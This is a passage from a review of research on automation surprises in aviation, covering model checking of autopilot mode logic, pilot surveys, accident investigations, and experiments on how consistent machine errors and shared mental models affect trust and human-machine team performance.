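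The next search found a problem with the capture button, which arms altitude capture on the first press and disarms it on the second. If the second press came after the autopilot had entered ALT CAP, the pilot would expect the climb to continue, but the aircraft would still level off. Rushby thought the best solution was not obvious, so for simplicity he made the autopilot ignore the button during ALT CAP. Murφ then searched all seven reachable states and found no disagreement.

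This clean result doesn't rule out surprises for a real pilot. Rushby wrote the last repair as a restriction on the button press itself, so it applied to the mental model as well as to the autopilot. The mental model therefore includes the fact that the button does nothing during ALT CAP, even though it was supposed to leave ALT CAP out. A real pilot with the simpler model could still press the button and wrongly believe he had cancelled the level-off. The repair leaves what Degani and Heymann call an augmenting state, and it also removes one way of directing the aircraft.

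Rushby tested a display in the same way. To represent a pilot who misremembers, he added an event that flips the pilot's belief about whether altitude capture is armed. Murφ then found many violations. Next he added a light that shows when capture is armed, and had the pilot correct his belief from the light before every action. With this change, the pilot's belief was right after every action. But the test assumes a pilot who always looks at the light and understands it at once, unlike many of the pilots in the eye-tracking study. The captain in Palmer's example also had a display, and the word "ALT" disappeared from it when capture was disarmed, a tenth of a second before he turned the wheel. A model in which the pilot always reads the display first would not have revealed his mistake.

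### Why operators' models are simpler

Operators can infer rules that are too simple from what they have seen, and they can also forget exceptions they once learned. Javaux (2002), in *A method for predicting errors when interacting with finite state systems*, connects the user's knowledge of a system with implicit learning, which is learning through experience without deliberate study. Rushby reports that Javaux and Peter Polson had suggested that people unconsciously drop the parts of a model they rarely use. People can therefore forget a condition that seldom affects the outcome.

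Changing between VERT SPD and IAS cancels the level-off only during altitude capture (ALT CAP), near the end of a climb. A pilot who has changed modes without trouble on hundreds of climbs may therefore remember that the change normally leaves the level-off in place but forget this exception.

Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe used a questionnaire in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises* and found that many pilots do have trouble with this part of the automation. In one scenario, an aircraft is beginning to level off when a controller assigns an altitude below the aircraft. The pilot dials in the new altitude, but the aircraft keeps climbing and never levels off. Of the 89 airline pilots given this scenario, 44 gave only acceptable explanations, 37 gave no acceptable ones, and eight gave a mixture. Across all the scenarios, neither flying experience nor experience with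 automation predicted how well pilots did.

Mauro and colleagues point out that manual flying has no equivalent of a capture mode that stops responding to new instructions. The altitude at which the mode begins also varies with the aircraft's speed and height, so pilots cannot learn a fixed number. The questionnaire task was probably easier than the task in flight, because pilots only had to explain behaviour that had been described to them, and foreseeing it would be harder. Pilots who rated the flight management system as more predictable also gave better explanations overall. Understanding the rules may have made the system seem predictable, though a correlation cannot establish that.

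If simplification follows regular patterns, analysts could use those patterns to construct better mental models. Rushby proposed taking the model taught in the training material, removing the parts that pilots will forget according to Javaux, and checking what remains against the machine. He also proposed measuring a design by the simplest mental model that can keep track of it. If even that model needs many states, the design is probably too complex to operate reliably. Designers could use this measure to test whether the "simple but complete" model that Mumaw wanted pilots to have is possible for a given autopilot. Rushby listed both proposals as future work and did not try them in the paper.

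### Limits of the method

A search covers every state in the model, but the analyst decides what goes into it. Rushby chose a mental model for the pilot that exposed a known incident, and he said he had no idea whether his version of the autopilot matched the real one. A different guess about the pilot could produce a false alarm or hide a real surprise. Rushby defended his guess by arguing that designers are looking for error-prone designs, so they do not need to reproduce any one pilot's beliefs. That is reasonable when the search finds something, but if it finds nothing, the result holds only for pilots whom the mental model resembles.

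The number of states also grows quickly with the number of settings. A machine with ten on-off settings has 1,024 possible states, and one with thirty has more than a billion. Rushby reported that model checkers routinely handled tens of millions of states, but numerical quantities such as altitude can exceed any such limit. Analysts therefore simplify their models. Rushby's model records only whether the aircraft is near its target or has reached it, and it allows impossible sequences, such as reaching the target before getting near it. These extra sequences can cause false alarms, but they cannot hide a disagreement of the kind he was looking for, because the model still includes every sequence the real aircraft could follow.

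More realistic models make the problem worse. In *Formally verifying human–automation interaction as part of a system model*, Bolton and Bass (2010) combined separate models of the operator's goals, the operator's tasks, the interface, the automation and the surroundings for a single programmable device. Each added model multiplies the combinations to search. In their review of the field, *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu therefore describe formal verification as a way to prove properties of an "appropriately scaled" model.

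A model checker also doesn't show how likely a surprise is. Murφ treats the captain's turn of the wheel as one possible event among several, whether the chance to make that mistake lasts a tenth of a second or a minute. Simulation can represent time and the aircraft's movement, but each run follows only one course of events. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combined the two to look for problems between pilots and automation early in design. In an agent-based simulation, the pilot and the automation are separate programs that act on each other over time. For example, a model checker could find a sequence of events that leads to a surprise, and a simulation could then show how far the aircraft would stray before the pilot noticed.

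Many surprises do not come from the mode logic. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, examined 234 incident reports from 2012 in which airline pilots described unexpected actions by the automation. They classified only ten primarily as unexpected mode changes. This probably undercounts mode problems, because they classified any case that affected altitude or course by that effect. But other reports involved failed components, faulty displays or pilots' mistakes in programming the flight computer. A model like Rushby's, which leaves out sensors and typed entries, would not reveal those problems.

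The method also requires that the analyst can write down the machine's rules. This is possible for an autopilot because engineers specified its modes. A system that learns its behaviour from data, such as a large language model, has no table of transitions that an analyst can read and compare with a user's expectations. Analysts can still check the conventional software around it. If a coding agent has one mode for proposing changes and another for making them, a model checker could search for ways a user might think the agent is only proposing changes when it is free to edit files. The search would cover what the agent is permitted to do in each mode, but not predict which changes it will make.

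## How common and how harmful are automation surprises?

Airline pilots seem to experience an automation surprise a few times a year, and very few of these surprises do any harm. The best estimate comes from a Dutch survey about ordinary flying. In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts (2017) calculated from the answers of 200 pilots that each had about three a year.

### Three surprises a year

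*Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) describes the same survey in more detail. The researchers found volunteers through the Dutch Airline Pilots Association, on pilots' websites and at briefings before flights. The median respondent was 38 years old and had flown 7,500 hours. The researchers asked each pilot to describe the most recent time the automation had made them say something like "What is it doing now?"

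The threshold for counting an event as an automation surprise is low. One pilot said that if you program a new approach while already on one, the aircraft may turn back towards the point where the approach begins. The pilot knew why this happens but was still surprised for a fraction of a second. Landman (2017) distinguishes this kind of surprise, a mismatch between expectation and new information, from startle, a bodily reaction to something sudden or threatening, so a pilot can be surprised without being startled.

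The median respondent flew 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year is roughly one in every 110 flights. About 90% of the surprises that pilots described did not lead to an undesired aircraft state, the industry's term for a position, speed or configuration that reduces the margin of safety. One pilot reported damage to the aircraft. De Boer and Dekker estimated that about once every three years a pilot would have a surprise serious enough to report.

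De Boer and Hurts found that surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex flight modes, and during duty periods of more than eight hours. In the questionnaire by Mauro and colleagues, however, experience did not predict how well pilots explained the automation. Experienced pilots could have fewer surprises without understanding the system any better if they have learned what it does in familiar situations and avoid the modes they don't know.

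The estimate of three a year could be too high, because pilots who had surprises to report may have been more willing to answer. *Questionnaire 'human interaction on the flight deck'*, a notice on a pilots' forum that appears to belong to this survey, described the subject as surprise and confusion with automation. The estimate could also be too low, because pilots have probably forgotten many surprises that lasted a fraction of a second.

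### Accidents, incidents and ordinary flights

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the airline industry reviewed more serious events. Their joint working group included manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers, among them Sarter and Woods. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group's *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) covers the systems that control an aircraft's path and speed, and draws mainly on four kinds of data:

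| Data | Number | Main limitation |
|---|---:|---|
| Accident reports | 26 | Investigators often cannot ask the crew what they intended |
| Major incident reports | 20 | The group chose only incidents relevant to its subject |
| Reports by pilots and controllers, 2001–2007 | 734 | People wrote them from memory, and chose whether to write them |
| Ordinary flights watched by trained observers | 9,155 | Observers can see what a crew does, but not all that it believes |

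Mode selection errors played a part in seven of the 26 accidents (27%). In about a quarter, pilots had been overconfident in the automation. In more than half, they had been "out of the control loop", meaning they were not following the flight closely enough to take over when they needed to. These categories overlap, and a mode selection error isn't always a surprise, since a crew may realise at once that it has pressed the wrong button.

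The working group also analysed more than 2,200 of the observers' written accounts, from flights on which they had rated the crew's use of automation as either outstanding or no better than marginal. How crews used modes contributed to over 40% of the low ratings, both in the climb and in the descent and landing.

None of these percentages measures how often automation causes accidents. The group selected the 26 accidents because they involved flight path management, so the 27% does not apply to airline accidents in general. The survey could not measure the chance of an accident because it covered only 180 surprises, nearly all of them harmless.

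The two sets of figures are compatible. Pilots could truthfully report that surprises are a nuisance while investigators kept finding that they had contributed to accidents. Suppose, for illustration, that one flight in 100 involves a surprise and one surprise in 100,000 ends in an accident. A pilot who had three surprises a year for 35 years would have about 105 in a career, and would almost certainly never have an accident because of one. But an industry with 30 million flights a year would have 300,000 surprises, three of which would end in accidents.

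The harm a surprise does also depends on what else is happening. *Startle Update* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports on simulator tests in which the automatic heading control failed and a bird strike followed. Crews struggled far more than the researchers had expected, although all of them landed.

The survey also leaves out surprises that pilots never noticed, since they could report only the ones they did. One airline told the working group about a flight computer that could not correctly handle a common instruction to be at a certain altitude by a certain point on the route. Crews could enter the instruction normally and it would look right at a glance, but the guidance would be wrong. A crew might never discover the error if a controller changed the instruction before the aircraft reached that point.

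### Three accidents

In June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. About an hour later, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. After losing the satellite signal, the receiver switched to estimating the ship's position from its heading and speed, without correcting for wind or current. The autopilot steered by this estimate until the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where the officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt.

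The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 1997 that the receiver had sounded a brief alarm and then showed the change of mode only in small letters on its display. The officers did not expect the change and did not notice it for about a day and a half. They kept checking the ship's position, but they took it from the same receiver and did not compare it with a separate radio navigation system that was working. The NTSB blamed their overreliance on the automation, as well as their training and the design of the bridge equipment.

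Asiana Airlines Flight 214 was too high as it approached San Francisco in July 2013. The captain at the controls was experienced but new to the Boeing 777. He selected a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the panel, but that altitude was above the aircraft, so it began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a hold mode, in which it leaves the levers in place and does not control speed. The captain expected the autothrottle to maintain speed. The aircraft slowed to more than 30 knots below its target speed and struck the seawall in front of the runway, and three passengers died.

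The NTSB found in 2014 that the crew had failed to monitor their speed and had abandoned the landing too late. It also found that the captain had misunderstood how the autopilot and autothrottle worked together, and that the accident was partly due to the complexity of these systems and the way Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described them. The autothrottle on the older 737-300 has a similar hold mode during takeoff, which many pilots in Sarter and Woods's experiment failed to predict.

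The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a false reading from a single sensor caused MCAS, the system that could disable the switch under the control column, to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Indonesian investigators and the NTSB found that Boeing had assumed pilots would quickly recognise and counteract an unwanted nose-down movement. When Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator, it did not include the other warnings that the same sensor fault would set off, so the test pilots faced a much clearer problem than the airline crews did.

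After the first accident, Boeing told airlines how crews should respond. Ethiopian investigators reported that the second crew switched off the motor MCAS was using, but could not then move the tail by hand with the trim wheel. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crew had some idea of what MCAS might do, but their means of redirecting it did not work well enough at the speed they were flying.

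### Lapses of monitoring or ordinary sense-making?

The NTSB found that the crew of Asiana 214 did not watch the speed and that the captain did not understand the autothrottle. Researchers disagree about which of these two kinds of explanation matters more for automation surprises. De Boer and Dekker used the Dutch survey to compare a model of each kind.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model starts from complacency. An operator who has never seen the automation fail comes to trust it too much, pays less attention to it, and loses track of what is happening. The longer nothing contradicts that trust, the greater the potential for complacency, but even a single failure may reduce trust considerably. The model compares how operators divide their attention with an ideal, so the natural remedy is to make them less prone to complacency.

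Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016) model surprise as part of how people make sense of a complex situation. Pilots interpret what they see through their current understanding, and may overlook or explain away signs that do not fit. They are surprised when the mismatch becomes too large to ignore, and then have to find a new explanation. On this view, even attentive pilots can be expected to experience surprises, and training should prepare crews for ambiguous situations and conflicting information.

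De Boer and Dekker derived three contrasting predictions from the models, and judged that the survey favoured the sense-making model on all three:

- **Loss of trust.** If complacency is the cause, a surprise should greatly reduce trust. Of 180 pilots, 106 (59%) said that their trust had not changed, and only 17 (9%) put the loss in the upper half of the scale.
- **Discovery.** A complacent pilot should need an alarm or a colleague to point out the problem. Of 176 pilots, 89% said they had noticed it themselves.
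- **Cause.** Complacency predicts that pilots will blame too much trust and poor awareness of the situation, while sense-making predicts that they will blame a lack of knowledge. Pilots could name several causes, and 19% named a lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems. De Boer and Dekker give the share for too much trust as 12%.

The result on trust is the most informative of the three, but it is still weak evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey claimed only that a failure *may* reduce trust, and a pilot with thousands of hours has already had many surprises, so one more may have little effect on trust. De Boer and Dekker's statistical test showed that the answers were not spread evenly over the six points of the scale, but neither model predicts an even spread.

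The result on discovery largely reflects the question, which asked pilots about a time when they had exclaimed at the automation. A pilot who exclaims has usually noticed something. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* could not have answered such a question before they ran aground, yet complacency would produce exactly this kind of case. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that pilots may also prefer to remember solving a problem themselves, though they consider this slightly far-fetched.

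The comparison of causes contains an error. Thirty-eight pilots blamed too much trust, which is 12% of the 315 causes that pilots named but 21% of the 180 surprises. The 19% for lack of knowledge appears to be a share of surprises. If so, pilots blamed too much trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge. When pilots rated how often each cause plays a part in surprises generally, on a scale from 1 to 6, lack of knowledge scored only slightly higher, at 3.1 compared with 2.9 for too much trust.

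A much larger share of pilots, 63%, blamed a system malfunction. De Boer and Dekker take this as support for sense-making, because certified aircraft systems seldom fail, so the pilots had probably misunderstood a system that was working. That must be true in some cases, but we can't tell from the survey how many. Observers in the working group's data recorded some kind of aircraft malfunction on 20% of ordinary flights. Most of those malfunctions may not have involved the automation, but Trippe and Mauro also found that failed components caused some of the surprises in their incident reports.

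So the survey leans slightly towards sense-making. The observers' accounts are better evidence that attention alone is not enough. The working group found that crews who correctly called out and cross-checked their modes could still become confused about them. The crews who avoided confusion did so by anticipating what a mode would do, with more knowledge and fuller briefings than their procedures required. These crews may have been better at everything, so the comparison does not prove that anticipation made the difference. It is consistent with a small simulator study, *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures* (Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop, 2014), which linked better handling of a fuel leak to technical knowledge combined with a suitable level of trust.

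The two explanations can also both be true, and the eye-tracking study of Boeing 747 pilots found failures of both kinds. Laboratory experiments can measure how often people check a machine, which a survey about remembered surprises cannot.

### Surprises and the safety record

Automation has probably prevented far more harm in airline flying than surprises have caused. The working group wrote in 2013 that commercial aviation had never been safer, and that automated flight path systems had contributed significantly. It said that terrain warnings and approach procedures that guide the descent had greatly reduced the risk of flying a working aircraft into the ground. It cited the 2009 ditching of a US Airways Airbus in the Hudson River, where an automatic limit on how far the nose could rise helped. *Automation Policy* (2013), from the European aviation regulator EASA, also describes significant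 safety advantages but warns that newer pilots may lack the basic flying skills needed when the automation fails.

The benefit of automation is hard to quantify because training, air traffic control and aircraft reliability improved over the same decades, and there is seldom a report of an accident that automation prevented. Mohrmann and colleagues cite a 2011 claim that the accident rate of the most automated generation of airliners had stopped falling. Even if that is right, a rate that has levelled off at a very low level does not show that automation is doing harm.

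The safety record also depends on pilots making up for what the automation cannot do. One airline told the working group that controllers changed the planned route or altitudes on nine out of ten flights. Observers regularly saw crews switch to simpler modes because the flight computer could not easily follow a new instruction. The record therefore reflects the work of both pilots and automation, and it would be a mistake to credit the automation for all of it while blaming the pilots for the surprises. The group asked for better training in the short term but did not recommend less automation. For later designs, it asked for fewer and simpler modes and clearer feedback when a mode changes.

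## Do people do better with a machine whose errors are consistent?

Nobody controls how regular the automation's behaviour is on real flights, but in a laboratory, researchers can keep a machine's reliability roughly fixed and change only the pattern of its errors. At roughly equal reliability, people should do better with a machine whose errors are consistent, because they can learn to allow for them.

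Suppose two machines each move a tool to a requested position. Machine A goes 8 millimetres too far on average, and its errors vary around that average with a standard deviation of 2. Machine B is right on average, but its errors have a standard deviation of 8.25. The average error is the machine's bias, and the square of the standard deviation is its variance. Together they give the mean squared error, a common measure of overall accuracy:

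*mean squared error = bias² + variance*

For A this is 8² + 2² = 68, and for B it is 0² + 8.25², which is also about 68. The formula works because each error is the bias plus a deviation from it, and the deviations average to zero.

The machines are equally accurate for someone who accepts whatever they do. But a partner who has learned A's bias can ask for a position 8 millimetres short of the target, which reduces A's typical error from about 8.25 millimetres to 2 and its mean squared error from 68 to 4. If A's deviations are independent, correcting for just one observed error brings the typical error down to about 2.8 millimetres, and correcting for the average of four brings it to about 2.2.

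No such correction works for B. If a partner adjusts each request for B's previous error, the next result contains two random errors instead of one, and the typical error rises to about 11.7 millimetres. The partner can still fix each error after seeing it, if the task allows, but this takes work every time.

### A missile game with biased helpers

Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Trust From Users’ Behaviours*, tested whether people benefit when a machine's errors are consistent. Thirty people, mostly postgraduate students, played a video game in which missiles fell towards cities. A software agent aimed a crosshair at the missiles, but only the player could fire, and the player could take over the aiming at any time. Each shot exploded in a small circle, so a slightly inaccurate shot could still destroy a missile.

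Two of the agents were reliable and two were unreliable. All four had some random scatter in their aim, and one agent in each pair also missed in a consistent direction, such as above and to the right of the target. The researchers picked this direction at random for each player and kept it the same. They ran the agents without players to match the hit rates within each pair, at about 70% for the reliable agents and 30% for the unreliable ones. A fifth agent aimed perfectly.

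Each player played alone first, then with each of the five agents in an order that varied between players. Each session had three 90-second rounds, so players had four and a half minutes to get used to each agent. A new missile appeared every four seconds in the first round, every two seconds in the next and every one second in the last.

| Agent | Share of missiles destroyed | Seconds per round the player moved the crosshair | Workload score | Trust (1 to 11) |
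|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.64 | 25.1 | – | – |
| Reliable, biased | 0.82 | 5.3 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| Reliable, random | 0.72 | 10.6 | 11.6 | 6.3 |
| Unreliable, biased | 0.60 | 24.2 | 14.6 | 2.2 |
| Unreliable, random | 0.58 | 27.7 | 15.5 | 2.2 |
| Perfect | 0.98 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 10.6 |

With the reliable agents, players destroyed 82% of the missiles when the agent's errors were consistent (the biased agent) and 72% when they were random. With the biased agent, players also took over the aiming for half as long, reported less workload and gave higher trust ratings. All these differences were statistically significant. The random agent and its player did barely better than the 70% that the agent achieved by itself, while the biased agent and its player clearly did better than either could alone.

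It is unclear how players achieved this, because they moved the crosshair less with the biased agent. They may have made smaller corrections, or timed their shots so that missiles flew into the explosion. Daronnat and colleagues interpret the result as compensation for a predictable error, but do not report how players compensated.

Consistency made little difference when the agents were unreliable. Players destroyed 60% of the missiles with the biased agent and 58% with the random one, and trusted both equally little. The only clear benefit was a slightly lower workload with the biased agent. Both results were below the 64% that players achieved alone, though only the random agent's shortfall was statistically significant. Players moved the crosshair for about as long as they had without help, so these agents saved them hardly any work. The agents may have hurt performance more than this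 comparison shows, since everyone played alone first and had more practice by the time they met the agents. The researchers acknowledged that they had made these two agents too unreliable for players to notice how their errors differed.

The paper contradicts itself about which agents were reliable. One passage in the methods lists a 70% hit rate for the agents labeled unreliable in the tables and a 30% rate for those labeled reliable. The tables are very probably right, because players did much better with the agents labeled reliable there and trusted them far more.

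A more serious problem is how the researchers matched the agents. They treated two agents as equally reliable if a statistical test found no significant difference between their hit rates, but such a test can miss a real difference. Part of the biased agent's advantage could therefore have come from slightly better aim, though the gap of ten percentage points in joint performance seems too large for aim to explain all of it.

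### Constant and variable faults in a milk plant

*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports a much-cited experiment on how consistent errors affect trust. Participants ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. They had to heat the milk enough to make it safe without burning it, and could set the pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. The pump delivered the requested flow, made a constant error or made a variable one. The flow display could have the same kinds of fault.

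Muir and Moray found that operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), summarising this and later work, reports that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large constant one. Lee and See add that trust can grow despite a systematic fault if the operator can find a way to control the process that allows for the fault.

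Greater trust does not necessarily improve joint performance. Operators in the 1996 experiment used the automation more when they trusted it, but they also monitored it less. The effect on performance depends on whether operators have learned to correct the fault.

A later replication suggests that they may not learn to do so. For the doctoral thesis *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt the plant and recruited 12 male students in Japan. The constant fault made the pump deliver 10% more than requested. The variable fault added a random error with a standard deviation of 2%. After at least eight training sessions, each student operated the plant four times under each of the nine combinations of pump and display. Three students let the main tank run empty, which shut down the plant, so the analysis covers only the other nine students.

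These nine did worse with the constant pump error, pasteurising about 91% of the milk compared with about 95% when the error was variable. One possible reason is that the constant error has a larger mean squared error if the operator corrects nothing, 100 compared with 4 for the variable error. A constant error can also accumulate. Over the 80 steps of a run, an uncorrected excess of 10% adds up to eight steps' worth of extra flow, while independent random errors of 2% would largely cancel and typically leave less than a fifth of one step's worth.

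An operator who had learned the 10% rule could have avoided this by asking for less. But interviews afterwards showed that some students had not identified the errors at all. Nine of the twelve knew that there were errors but could not say how the faults in the pump differed from those in the display. The students also left the pump on automatic about 64% of the time, compared with about 12% in the original experiment, so they may have had fewer chances to compare what they asked for with what they got.

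The replication only partly supports the earlier findings on trust. The type of pump error had no significant effect on overall trust, but the display did. Students rated their trust at 83 out of 100 when the display was accurate and 75 when its errors were variable. With nine people, the experiment could easily have missed other differences.

### Does trust begin with predictability?

Muir had also proposed that trust in a machine develops in three stages, which she adapted from research on close relationships between people. The first stage is predictability, the impression that the machine acts consistently. The second is dependability, the judgement that the operator can count on the machine as a whole. The third is faith, the expectation that the machine will cope with situations the operator has not yet seen.

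To test this order, Muir and Moray asked operators to rate all three qualities and their overall trust, then looked at which quality best predicted trust at each stage. Faith was the best predictor at the beginning, followed by dependability and finally predictability, the reverse of what Muir had proposed.

Lee and See's explanation is that new operators had read what the automation was for but had seen little of what it did, so they could base their trust on its stated purpose before they could base it on its behaviour. On this view, trust depends on the information people have at the time and does not go through fixed stages.

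Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting human-machine trust* and found neither order. Dependability was the best predictor of overall trust throughout. In what appears to be the same replication, reported in Lee's thesis, ratings of dependability accounted for 90% of the variation in overall trust after the students had first used the automatic pump, compared with 45% for faith and 42% for predictability. Dependability still accounted for about 90% at the end. Two more experiments by Long, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, did not support either order.

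The result for dependability is less informative than it looks. Operators rated how far they could "count on the pump to do its job", which is close to rating how far they trusted it, so the two answers were likely to agree. At two of the four points, ratings of predictability and dependability were also too closely correlated for the analysis to separate their effects reliably.

The replication casts doubt on the claim that trust starts with faith, but it does not show that predictability is unimportant. Predictability could help people do the task even if ratings of it are poor predictors of trust. The missile game is better evidence of whether it helps, since the researchers varied the agents' consistency directly and measured the effect on the score.

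### A toolbar that guesses

Consistency did not improve performance in an experiment with an adaptive toolbar, which changes its buttons to show the ones the user is likely to need next. In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) asked whether designers should choose a simple rule that users can follow or a more accurate method that they cannot.

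The researchers gave 23 people a modified version of Microsoft Word. In each trial, participants saw a picture of a button and had to find and click that button. It was always in a pop-up menu, and sometimes also in an extra eight-button toolbar in the top right corner. The toolbar showed the eight buttons the person had used most recently in the predictable version, and changed at random in the unpredictable version. For each version, the researchers arranged the sequence so that the toolbar contained the right button either 50% or 70% of the time. They called this percentage accuracy, and it corresponds to the toolbar's reliability.

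Each set had 60 buttons, but the researchers left out the first ten as a warm-up. For the rest, raising the reliability from 50% to 70% cut the average time from 197 seconds to 177. It also raised how often participants used the toolbar when it had the right button, from 71% to 86%. Predictability had no significant effect on either measure. The average time was 188 seconds with the predictable toolbar and 186 with the random one.

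People did feel more in control with the predictable toolbar, rating their sense of control at 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.7 for the random one. Higher reliability increased this rating by a similar amount and also made the toolbar seem more useful and less frustrating. Gajos and colleagues found that participants were faster and less frustrated with the random toolbar at 70% reliability than with the predictable one at 50%, even though they recognised that the random one was less predictable.

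The researchers had expected predictability to have the greater effect on satisfaction and use. It may not have done so partly because the rule was hard to apply. Most participants could describe the rule after the experiment, but to apply it they had to remember whether a given button was among the last eight they had used. Even with the predictable toolbar, participants gave an average rating of only 3.7 out of 7 to the statement that they knew when it would have what they needed.

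The rule was also of little use to those who could apply it, because it could only save them a glance at the toolbar when the button was missing. Eye-tracking of 16 participants suggests that it did save some glances. They looked at the toolbar first and failed to find the button 34% of the time when the toolbar was predictable, and 41% when it was random. Someone who always looked there first would have failed 40% of the time. The sample was small, and any time saved did not show up in the main results.

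The experiment compared only one gain in reliability with one gain in predictability, so it does not establish that reliability matters more in general. A smaller gain in reliability might have mattered less than the gain in predictability, and Gajos and colleagues wrote that researchers still needed to find where the balance between the two changes. The random toolbar was also an extreme case, chosen to imitate an algorithm that users cannot understand at all. People might learn to predict some of what a real algorithm does.

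### When consistent errors help

For a person to benefit from consistent errors, the consistent part must be large compared with the scatter. A third machine with a bias of 2 millimetres and a standard deviation of 8 would also have a mean squared error of 68. Correcting its bias perfectly would only reduce its typical error from about 8.25 millimetres to 8. The bias can vary between situations, but the person must be able to tell which correction applies. This may be difficult with an AI system that classifies images or documents, because its errors can depend on many features of each case.

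People also need time to learn the pattern, unless someone tells them about it. A few minutes were enough in the missile game, where players saw the result of every shot. In the milk plant, most of the students still could not tell the pump's faults from the display's after four runs with each combination of faults. Lee and See cite earlier research by Victor Riley in which people relied on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand.

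The machine's errors must also stay the same after people have learned them. If an engineer removed machine A's bias without telling anyone, a partner who still asked for 8 millimetres less would miss by 8 millimetres in the other direction, and the mean squared error would return to 68. The team would perform worse than before the repair, even though the machine had become more accurate. Pilots who moved between aircraft with different versions of the flight computer's software had a similar problem.

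Knowing the pattern of a machine's errors helps only if the person can act on it. Players in the missile game could change the aim or choose when to fire, but the toolbar users could only decide where to look first. The practical value of predictability therefore often depends on directability. The correction must also take less effort than it saves, which is easier when one adjustment covers many cases.

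Finally, the machine must be reliable enough that a person does better with it than alone, counting both the work of correcting its errors and the errors that remain. The machine's own hit rate or error rate is not a good guide to this, as the earlier example of the pump with a constant shortfall shows. The unreliable agents in the missile game did not leave people better off, even when the agents' errors were biased in a constant direction. A machine that does leave people better off can still cause trouble later, because people tend to check a steadily reliable machine less often.

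## Do shared mental models help mixed teams of people and machines?

In the missile game, players could learn how the agent missed, but the agent learned nothing about the players. Members of a good human team learn to predict each other. For example, a surgical nurse holds out a clamp before the surgeon asks for it, and the surgeon reaches for it without looking. Researchers have tried to build machines that can predict their human partners and be predicted by them. Some of the results are encouraging, but few of the experiments isolate the effect of a shared mental model. The experiments also show that how much people like a machine partner is a poor guide to how well they perform with it.

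### The theory from human teams

Janis Cannon-Bowers, Eduardo Salas and Sharolyn Converse set out the theory of shared mental models in 1993 to explain how expert teams coordinate when they have no time to talk. They proposed that team members' mental models overlap enough to give them compatible expectations, so each can predict what the others will do and need. These models cover the equipment, the task, how the team works together, and teammates' skills and habits. Members' models need not be identical. For example, a surgical nurse needs to know when the surgeon is about to start repairing an artery, but not how to repair it.

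Researchers measure the overlap between members' mental models by questioning them separately and comparing their answers. They may ask each member to rate how closely pairs of concepts, such as airspeed and altitude, are related. *Human-Robot Cross-Training* (Nikolaidis and Shah, 2013) describes another method, from a military simulation, in which each member wrote down the actions that everyone on the team should take. If two members choose the same action at eight of ten steps, their overlap is 0.8.

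In 2010, Leslie DeChurch and Jessica Mesmer-Magnus combined 65 studies of team cognition, which includes shared mental models and knowledge of who knows what. They found that it had a correlation of just under 0.4 with team performance. This is a substantial link, but it corresponds to only roughly 15% of the variation between teams. The correlation also doesn't establish which came first, since a team that works well together has more chance to develop a common view of the task.

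Nikolaidis and Shah cite research in which human teams with similar mental models did better than teams whose models were more accurate but less similar. This makes sense when the members mainly have to fit in with one another, but it is doubtful that the finding applies when one member is a machine. For example, two pilots may both believe that pulling back the thrust levers is enough to abort a takeoff at 40 knots. Their mental models are very similar, but the autothrottle will still push the levers forward.

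### What can a machine share?

Researchers have used the term "shared mental model" for three different things. When a robot arm hands parts to a worker assembling a gearbox, the robot may have a model of the worker, such as a record that she fits the left bearing first. The worker may have a model of the robot, which tells her that it waits until she has put down her screwdriver. Or both may use one model of the task, such as a list of the steps and who does each. A team can have one of these without the others. For example, the robot might predict the worker's next move almost perfectly while she has no idea what it will do.

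Nikolaidis and Shah tried to align the robot's and the person's models through cross-training, in which human teammates learn one another's jobs by doing them. They recruited 36 people from MIT to work with an industrial robot called Abbie. The person placed screws in three positions and the robot drilled them. Even for this simple job, some people wanted to place all the screws before any drilling began, while others wanted the robot to drill each one before they placed the next.

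The researchers asked each participant which method they preferred and then started the robot on a clearly different one. Participants trained with a virtual version of the robot in one of two groups. In the first group, the person and the robot swapped roles. When the person placed screws, the robot updated its estimate of what the person would do next. When the person drilled, the robot raised the value it assigned to the actions the person had chosen. In the second group, the person always placed the screws and rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad.

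After training, participants chose the drilling action they wanted from the robot at each step. On average, 96% of these choices matched the robot's plan in the role-swapping group, compared with 75% in the rating group. Nikolaidis and Shah also measured how uncertain the robot was about the person, using entropy:

*entropy = −Σ p log p*

*p* is the probability the robot assigns to each thing the person might do next, and the researchers averaged the uncertainty over the steps of the job. With logarithms to base 2, a robot that assigns 50% to each of two placements has an uncertainty of 1 bit. If it assigns 90% to one of them, its uncertainty falls to about 0.47 bits. Among the 28 people who kept their preferred method, the robot's uncertainty fell further when they had swapped roles with it.

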